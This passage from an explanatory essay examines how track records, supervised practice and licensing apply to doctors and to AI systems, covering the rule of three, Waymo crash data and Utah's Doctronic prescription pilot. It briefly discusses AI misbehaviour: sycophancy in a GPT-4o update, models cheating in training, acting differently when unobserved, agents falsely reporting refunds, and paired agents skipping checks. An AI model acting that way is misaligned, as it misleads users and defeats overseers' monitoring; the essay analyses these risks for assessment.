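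The 2004 figures are estimates that assume the controls were typical of the school's 6,330 graduates. In all three studies, a poor record raised the risk, but about 95 to 98 of every 100 people with one avoided the outcome studied, much as with warning signs on a bar application. The 2008 paper called unprofessional behaviour "a weak signal for the rare event of disciplinary action" and advised against using the ratings to dismiss trainees.

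The ratings may be more informative than these results suggest. The 2008 study left out trainees who never qualified as specialists, probably including some of the worst. Its measure of misconduct was also crude, since 138 of the 638 disciplined doctors had merely failed to meet a requirement such as continuing education. More serious misconduct may never have reached a board. The risk of discipline did fall steadily as ratings improved, from 4.0 per cent at the bottom of the scale to 0.5 per cent at the top, though the bottom group had only 126 people.

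Other research broadly supports the finding that early problems predict later ones. AHRQ PSNet's *Do professionalism lapses in medical school predict problems in residency* (2020) summarises a study by Krupat and colleagues of students who had appeared before their school's review board over their conduct. These students were more likely than matched classmates to need remedial help or face a disciplinary review in later training, and more likely to be sued or sanctioned once they were practising.

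A British study found different warning signs. The GMC's *Risk factors at medical school for subsequent professional misconduct* lists being male, coming from a lower social background and failing early exams. The study compared 59 doctors who had faced misconduct proceedings with 236 who had not, and being male had an odds ratio of 9.8, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study IDs risk factors for bad physician behavior*. Sex made no difference in the 2005 American study, while being male doubled the risk in the 2008 one. Estimates that vary this much are a reason to distrust the exact figures from small studies. The regulator sensibly concluded that schools should offer struggling students more support.

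### What a clean record proves

Most candidates have no recorded failures. A clean record limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

Suppose that a candidate fails in a share *p* of cases, and that the cases are independent of each other. The chance of getting through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

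(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if an assessor sees no failures in n cases, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is about one in 100 after 300 cases without a failure, and about one in 10,000 after 30,000. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million cases without a failure. A single failure in 30,000 cases would raise the bound from 3 in 30,000 to about 4.7 in 30,000.

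Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read reports of new keyhole operations. None of the reports they examined mentioned a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the risk ran from 4 in 1,000 operations in the largest series to 120 in 1,000 in the smallest. They added that a high bound may only mean that few patients have had the operation, not that it is dangerous.

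The bound holds only if the cases are independent and the chance of failure stays constant, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, points out. If 30,000 conversations consist of 300 situations that each came up a hundred times, and the candidate handles each situation the same way every time, then *n* is 300 and the bound is 1 per cent.

Unseen failures weaken the bound as well. If somebody notices only a share *d* of the failures, a case produces a noticed failure with probability *dp*, and the bound becomes

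*p* ≈ 3/(*dn*)

If people notice only one failure in ten, 30,000 clean cases put the upper bound on the failure rate at one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. If nobody notices failures, *d* is zero, and a clean record of any length is no evidence that failures are rare.

### Whose record it is

A medical licence names one person, but the name of an AI product can cover several models in succession. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout, so anyone who trusted the update because of GPT-4o's earlier record was relying on the conduct of a different model.

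A model's conduct can also change greatly within a single training run, as it did in Google's small experiment on penalties for shortcuts. A track record from one product may not apply to another that runs the same model with different settings.

A model's short time in use limits its track record more for slow failures than for fast ones. A popular model can handle 30,000 cases in an afternoon, so a new version can soon build a long record of whether it lies or leaks secrets. But the disciplined doctors in the 2008 study had typically begun their training 11 years earlier. If a model's bad advice takes two years to do visible harm, the developer may have replaced the model before anyone can measure that harm.

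A developer can transfer part of a record to a new version by replaying old cases. It gives the new version thousands of situations that the old one handled, compares the two versions' decisions, and has people examine the cases where they differ. If the versions differ in only 20 of 10,000 cases and reviewers prefer the new decision in most of these, the old record is reasonable evidence about the new version on cases of that kind. Replay works less well for long conversations, because once the new version gives a different reply, nobody knows what the user would have said next. The developer also has to keep the replayed cases out of training, or the new version may have learned them.

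Nobody could yet repeat the 2008 study with AI systems, because it needed tens of thousands of trainees to detect a modest link between early conduct and later misconduct, and each developer releases only a handful of major models a year. If a model cheats on its tasks during training, the developer should treat that as a warning, but it can't look up how often models with that history go on to cause harm.

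### Many copies and rare situations

Suppose a hospital group employs a thousand doctors, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance a day of telling a relative something the patient wanted kept secret. The group will see about one breach a day and soon know it has a problem.

Now suppose the group uses a thousand copies of one AI model, all with the same flaw. The flaw appears only when the records system labels next of kin in an unusual way, which happens across the whole group on one day in a thousand. On that day every copy reveals a secret. The average number of breaches is the same as with the doctors, one a day. But the chance that the first 300 days pass without a breach is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74 per cent. The group would then have a record of 300,000 clean days of work and not know about a serious flaw. In the rule of three, *n* is 300, the number of days on which the labelling could have changed,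 so the bound is 1 per cent a day.

One advantage of identical copies is that a developer who finds a flaw can correct it in all of them at once, which a hospital cannot do with a thousand doctors. However, the corrected model is a new version and needs its own track record.

The future may also differ from the past because people learn from how a model has behaved. If one user discovers that claiming to be a police officer makes a model reveal an address, others can copy the trick, and a request that came up once in a million conversations can become common within a week. A model's record in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to deliberate attempts to exploit it.

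### What the logs contain

A doctor's record contains only what colleagues happened to see and wrote down. LeBlanc, then a recent graduate, thought that much unprofessional behaviour never reached a student's file. An AI system's developer can log every exchange in full, along with every file the system opened and every payment it made, unless privacy rules or contracts prevent this. An assessor can search these logs for every instance of a particular fault, such as an agent falsely telling a customer that it had sent a refund.

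Failures can go unnoticed even when the logs are complete. People can read only a small sample. AI judges can read the rest, but they may miss the same problems the candidate missed. The logs also usually end when the conversation does, so they may show that a model advised a man to confront his business partner but not that the partner was innocent.

Many entries in public databases of AI incidents come from news reports, so they cover harms that somebody recognised and a journalist found interesting. The databases also rarely include how often the system worked without incident. If reports about a product double in a year, the product may have become worse, or twice as many people may be using it. The databases are useful for discovering kinds of failure nobody had thought to test for, but they are poor evidence of how often those failures happen.

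The assumption that the candidate wasn't performing for an observer may not hold for an AI system, because a model that recognises tests may also infer that somebody could read its ordinary conversations. This doesn't make the record less informative if somebody could read all its future conversations too, just as cameras in Helen's old pharmacy wouldn't matter if the new one had the same cameras. But an assessor should give a logged record less weight if the model moves to a setting where it can tell that nobody keeps logs, such as a customer's private computers.

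### Driverless cars and moral advice

Waymo's driverless taxis have one of the best track records of any AI system. Waymo reports that by June 2026 they had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. That is about 180 crashes instead of just over 1,000, a reduction of 82 per cent. Crashes with serious injuries were 95 per cent rarer.

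Waymo chose the comparison method, so its details matter. The method counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo vehicle, and excludes those that happened while it was legally parked, because police data on human drivers do the same. It also raises the human figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

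Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion with a stricter sample. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported that Waymo's rate of crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. According to Carrier Management (2026), the study covered about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human ones. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than people's. A good record in one city is therefore uncertain evidence of how the cars will perform in another.

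The record is also less informative about the rarest harms. By the rule of three, even 271 million miles without a fatal crash would show only that the fatal crash rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average for human drivers. The record covers only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026). The company treats the figures as a retrospective check and uses a separate safety case to judge whether its system is ready for the road.

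Still, an assessor can learn a great deal from these figures, because a crash is a definite event. The car's sensors record it, and American regulators require the company to report it. Miles driven show how many opportunities the car had to fail, and decades of police data show how human drivers perform. Even this evidence is fragile. The institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available, and it wants the federal monitoring system improved.

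Moral advice has almost none of these features. Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether to stop speaking to her sister, who she believes cheated her over their mother's will. The system says she owes her sister nothing, and she breaks off contact. The sister had been paying their mother's debts. The woman may never find out, and may tell her friends how helpful the advice was. A developer could collect a million conversations like hers without a complaint, but the rule of three would give an upper bound of three in a million on the rate of bad advice only if every piece of bad advice came to light. If one in 10,000 did, the bound would be 3 per cent, but nobody knows the real proportion, so the bound can't be calculated.

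People's satisfaction with moral advice is a poor substitute for a track record, because the most harmful advice may be what they most wanted to hear. There is also no human benchmark. Even if an assessor could establish that a model gives bad moral advice 2 per cent of the time, nobody would know whether friends, priests or family doctors do better.

Some moral failures can be counted, as crashes can. By comparing logs with other records, an assessor can count how often an agent lies about what it has done, reveals a confidence or spends money without permission. A long record of this kind deserves considerable weight. To assess advice, a developer could ask a random sample of users, with their consent, what happened six months later, and where possible ask the other people involved. Their accounts could reveal failures that don't appear in any log of the original conversation.

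## Supervised practice, limited licences and removal

Nobody can build a track record in a job before being allowed to do it, so professions admit beginners gradually. In the United States, most new doctors spend at least three years in a residency, a period of paid work under senior doctors. Suppose a new resident, Amira, has to start patients on insulin. At first a senior doctor stands beside her. Later she decides alone but reports before the nurse gives the dose, then reports the next morning, and eventually calls only when she wants advice. At each step, her supervisors learn things no examination could show them, such as whether she admits a mistake during a night shift. Giving her independence in steps also limits the harm she can do before they notice a problem, and they can move her back a step if she does badly.

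Other controls continue after training. A licence may be restricted, as when a nurse practitioner can prescribe only under an agreement with a doctor. Hospitals decide separately which procedures each doctor may perform there. Doctors must also continue their education. Medical boards investigate complaints and can order retraining, or suspend or revoke a licence.

These controls partly make up for how little anyone can predict at entry. An extra year of supervision burdens a doubtful candidate far less than a refusal would, so much weaker evidence can justify it.

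### What removal is for

Removing someone from a profession can protect the public, deter other members from misconduct, and express blame. Removal often does all three, but not always. An anaesthetist who develops dementia and starts misreading doses has to stop work to protect patients, although she has done nothing wrong and no threat could have prevented her errors. If a surgeon confesses on the day he retires that he once altered records to hide a fatal mistake, striking him off no longer protects patients, but it may still deter other surgeons, and it shows the patient's family that the profession condemns what he did.

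The three functions also need different evidence. Protection depends on predicting what the person will do next, whereas blame depends on proving what they did and whether they understood it. In 1976 an English court convicted Harold Shipman of forging prescriptions for pethidine, an opioid he was addicted to. The General Medical Council let him keep practising with a warning. Hardly any doctors who forge prescriptions for themselves go on to murder patients, and the council could not have predicted from the conviction that Shipman would. Its decision looks like a terrible failure to protect the public because we know what he did later.

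### Proposals to license clinical AI

Some health policy researchers want regulators to treat medical AI systems much like new doctors. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) start from a weakness in current American rules. The Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks, but a general-purpose model can do many. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that one company may build such a model, another adapt it and a third add software to it, with nobody clearly accountable for the result.

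In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar proposal in JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described how the proposal might work in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examination | Technical tests of each competence the system claims | At least the median human score on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, plus relevant specialty exams |
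| Supervised period | A pilot in accredited "implementation centers" | A set number of patients in the clinic, with clinicians reviewing cases |
| Scope | Approved functions, patient groups and degree of autonomy | Defined tasks in one setting, such as taking histories but not prescribing alone |
| Renewal | Updated tests every year, plus reports on clinical performance | Every one or two years, with continuing monitoring |
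| Regulator | Ideally a federal digital licensing board; state medical boards could handle discipline | A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight |

The examination is the weakest part of both proposals, because an AI system may pass without the other abilities that a pass usually indicates in a medical student. The supervised period is more promising because it tests the system on the patients it will treat. Bergman insists on local testing for this reason. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, to show that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results elsewhere.

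Neither proposal, as Penn LDI describes it, includes a separate test of moral competence. The licensing exam has a few ethics questions, but the other requirements concern clinical performance. Bressman mentions sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a risk that needs study. In a human residency, moral assessment happens almost by accident, since a supervisor who works beside Amira for three years will probably find out if she lies about having examined a patient. Reviewers who read an AI system's case notes may never discover similar dishonesty unless they check, for example, whether it told a patient about a blood test it had been unable to see.

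Licensing has critics on both sides. Supporters of medical AI suspect doctors of protecting their incomes. An official at the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose template is the basis for many state bills to license AI medical services, made that argument in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* Doctors do have an interest in keeping competitors out, but we can't infer from this whether a particular system is safe. Bressman worries that clinicians may lose skills or never acquire them. If AI systems take over the routine cases on which residents learn, there may eventually be too few competent doctors to supervise the AI.

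### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is already trying something close to a residency. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has processed prescription renewals for people in the state. Prescribing without a licence is normally illegal, but the state can waive specific rules for a limited time to test an AI product. It has done so for Doctronic under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

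The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190. It cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle, and the system checks the prescription against a national database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness, and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

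The agreement has three phases, each with less supervision than the last:

1. A doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. This phase covers 1,000 patients.
3. Doctors review between 5 and 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The first phase was originally to cover 250 patients, though the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total. According to the same document, each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions before that group can advance, and the office must still approve the move. This is a clear improvement, because 250 prescriptions spread over 190 drugs average little more than one per drug, and good judgement about hay fever tablets is weak evidence of good judgement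 about blood thinners.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical decision and that patients could otherwise stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and that the board's role was advisory. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the board, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

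The state removed two drugs from the pilot's list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days. The memorandum did not propose requiring access to a patient's full medical record, because this would exclude many people who have no regular doctor, but it acknowledged that such records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot does.

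About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefits. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Its initial term ran until October 2026, and the office's rules require a new decision to continue the pilot.

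### What the agreement rates measure

In May the state published a data sheet on the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and thought 69 per cent of the referrals appropriate. For every 100 requests, that gives:

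| System's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | 65.5 | 6.5 (wanted more information) | 72 |
| Refer to a doctor | 19.3 | 8.7 (thought it overcautious) | 28 |
| Total | 84.8 | 15.2 | 100 |

The data sheet also gives a figure of 97 per cent. According to Fierce Healthcare, this is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors approved, with the second doctor looking at a case only when the first wanted more information. The figure overstates the system's performance because second doctors did not review the renewals that the first had approved, and they would probably have questioned some of those.

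The first doctors' 91 per cent has problems too. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it should have asked. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. This is reassuring if the doctors disagreed over borderline cases, but less so if some were careless.

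Doctronic's agreement doesn't specify how often doctors must agree with its system's decisions, but a later agreement with another company does. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion, whose system renews psychiatric prescriptions, to reach more than 98 per cent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. A system with a long-run disagreement rate of 3 per cent would still have about a 13 per cent chance of passing the first stage, compared with 89 per cent for a system with a rate of 1 per cent. The system with the higher rate would average 30 disagreements in the second stage and almost certainly fail, but by then patients could already have received the disputed drugs.

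A pass mark can also be too high. If two careful doctors agree on only 91 per cent of renewals, even an excellent system would probably have trouble reaching 98. A company could still reach it by hiring reviewers who approve whatever they see. The state could detect this by adding a few plainly wrong recommendations to the reviewers' queue.

None of these figures measures moral competence, although routine renewals can raise moral questions. The drug list includes donepezil, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. If a patient's son answers the system's questions for her, someone should ask whether she still wants the drug and whether he has authority to decide. A reviewer who checks only the dose and drug interactions would mark the renewal as correct even if nobody had asked either question.

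Success in one phase may also be weak evidence of success in the next if the company changes the system in between. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many referrals overcautious. That may well help patients, but the tuned system would be more permissive than the one the doctors reviewed. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted product without comparable scrutiny. A sensible rule would return a system to the first phase for any type of case in which a change makes it more permissive.

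### Who has something to lose

Restricted scope and staged autonomy work at least as well for AI systems as for people. Software can block a system from renewing opioids, whereas the same restriction on a doctor works only if the doctor obeys it. Revocation can also protect patients faster, because a regulator can make a developer switch off every copy at once, but this also makes it more disruptive. If Bergman's rural clinic depends on an AI system, its patients may have nobody else to see when the system loses its licence, so the regulator may hesitate to revoke it. The licence could require the clinic to keep a backup arrangement with human doctors. It should also prevent a developer from bringing back a banned model under a new name with minor changes. The public database of disciplined models that Bressman and colleagues propose would help prevent this.

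Deterrence is harder to transfer, because a model has no career to lose. Amira has spent years and a great deal of money on becoming a doctor, and if she lost her licence she would lose her income and reputation. A model might behave better if it had learned that regulators withdraw models that cheat, but this would hardly reassure an assessor. It would be like the medical student who tells a patient the truth only because the software has logged the dose, and it might cheat when it expected not to be caught.

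The people who build and deploy the model do have something to lose, so the threat has to fall on them. Bressman's proposal makes the supervising clinician and institution liable while a licence is restricted or the task is high-risk, and shifts liability to the developer as the system gains autonomy. This is reasonable if the clinician can check the system's work. A doctor who has ten seconds to approve each renewal would be blamed for decisions she had no time to check.

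Utah's office says that every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, but that doctor's licence is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Under the agreement, the state won't enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor relied on the system and had no direct contact with the patient. Patients therefore have to rely more on lawsuits. They keep their legal remedies if they are injured, and companies in the programme must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

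Lawsuits deter a developer only if they cost it enough. Suppose a precaution costs *c* a year and prevents *N* injuries, that a share *d* of injured patients win compensation, and that each receives *L*. A developer that cares only about money will take the precaution if

*c* < *N* × *d* × *L*

Suppose the precaution costs $50,000 and prevents two injuries a year, each doing $100,000 of harm. It is worth taking. If every injured patient recovered full damages, the developer would take the precaution because it would save $200,000. If only one in ten did, the expected saving would be $20,000, and the developer would be financially better off letting the injuries happen.

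Doctronic's terms of service would have made this problem much worse. Under them, the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and damages were capped at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. With a $200 cap, the precaution would save the developer at most $400 a year. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the disclaimer in March. The May memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot, and the office now bars companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

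Insurance can help, because an insurer that expects to pay claims may demand safer procedures before it offers cover. But a patient whose AI adviser flattered her into a bad decision may never make a claim. For such failures, regulators would do better to impose duties directly on developers, such as keeping logs and reporting known faults, alongside the disclosures they could borrow from the bar's form. They could then penalise a breach without waiting for an injured patient to sue.

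Blame also has to go to people, at least for now. Condemning a doctor makes sense partly because she can understand the charge and answer it, and nobody has shown that a model can do so in the relevant way. If managers ignored a warning that their system was renewing unsafe prescriptions, a regulator can publicly blame them. Sometimes nobody will have been careless, as with the anaesthetist who developed dementia, but the injured patient should still get compensation and an honest explanation.

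### Whether one agent's licence covers a team

A medical licence belongs to one person, but many AI products consist of several agents that divide up the work. Doctronic's proposal describes a "multi-agent AI system" and adds an automated judge that reviews all patient interactions. Someone licensing such a product might test each agent separately and assume that the whole system will perform well if each agent does.

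That assumption can fail even if every agent works properly alone. Suppose an agent checking prescriptions on its own catches 90 per cent of dangerous interactions, and a developer adds a second, equally good agent. If both check every case and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. But suppose each agent, seeing that it has a partner, skips half its checks at random and expects the other to do them. Each then catches 45 per cent and misses 55 per cent, so together they miss 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30 per cent. The team is three times as likely as the single agent to miss a dangerous interaction, although each member would pass an individual test.

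People behave like this too, which is one reason hospitals name the doctor in charge of each patient. A developer could similarly make one agent responsible for the final check and tell it not to rely on the others. Even then, the agents' mistakes may not be independent. Kohli's panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to only about two independent ones, and two agents built on the same model may overlook the same drug.

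The assessor should therefore test the team as it will work, by planting errors at each handover between agents and checking whether any agent stops them. The licence should cover that particular combination of agents and instructions. It shouldn't automatically cover each agent working alone, since an error-prone agent may have passed only because another corrected its mistakes. A developer that wanted to replace the agent checking drug interactions with a cheaper one would have to repeat at least part of the supervised period, much as Amira would if she left general medicine to become a surgeon.
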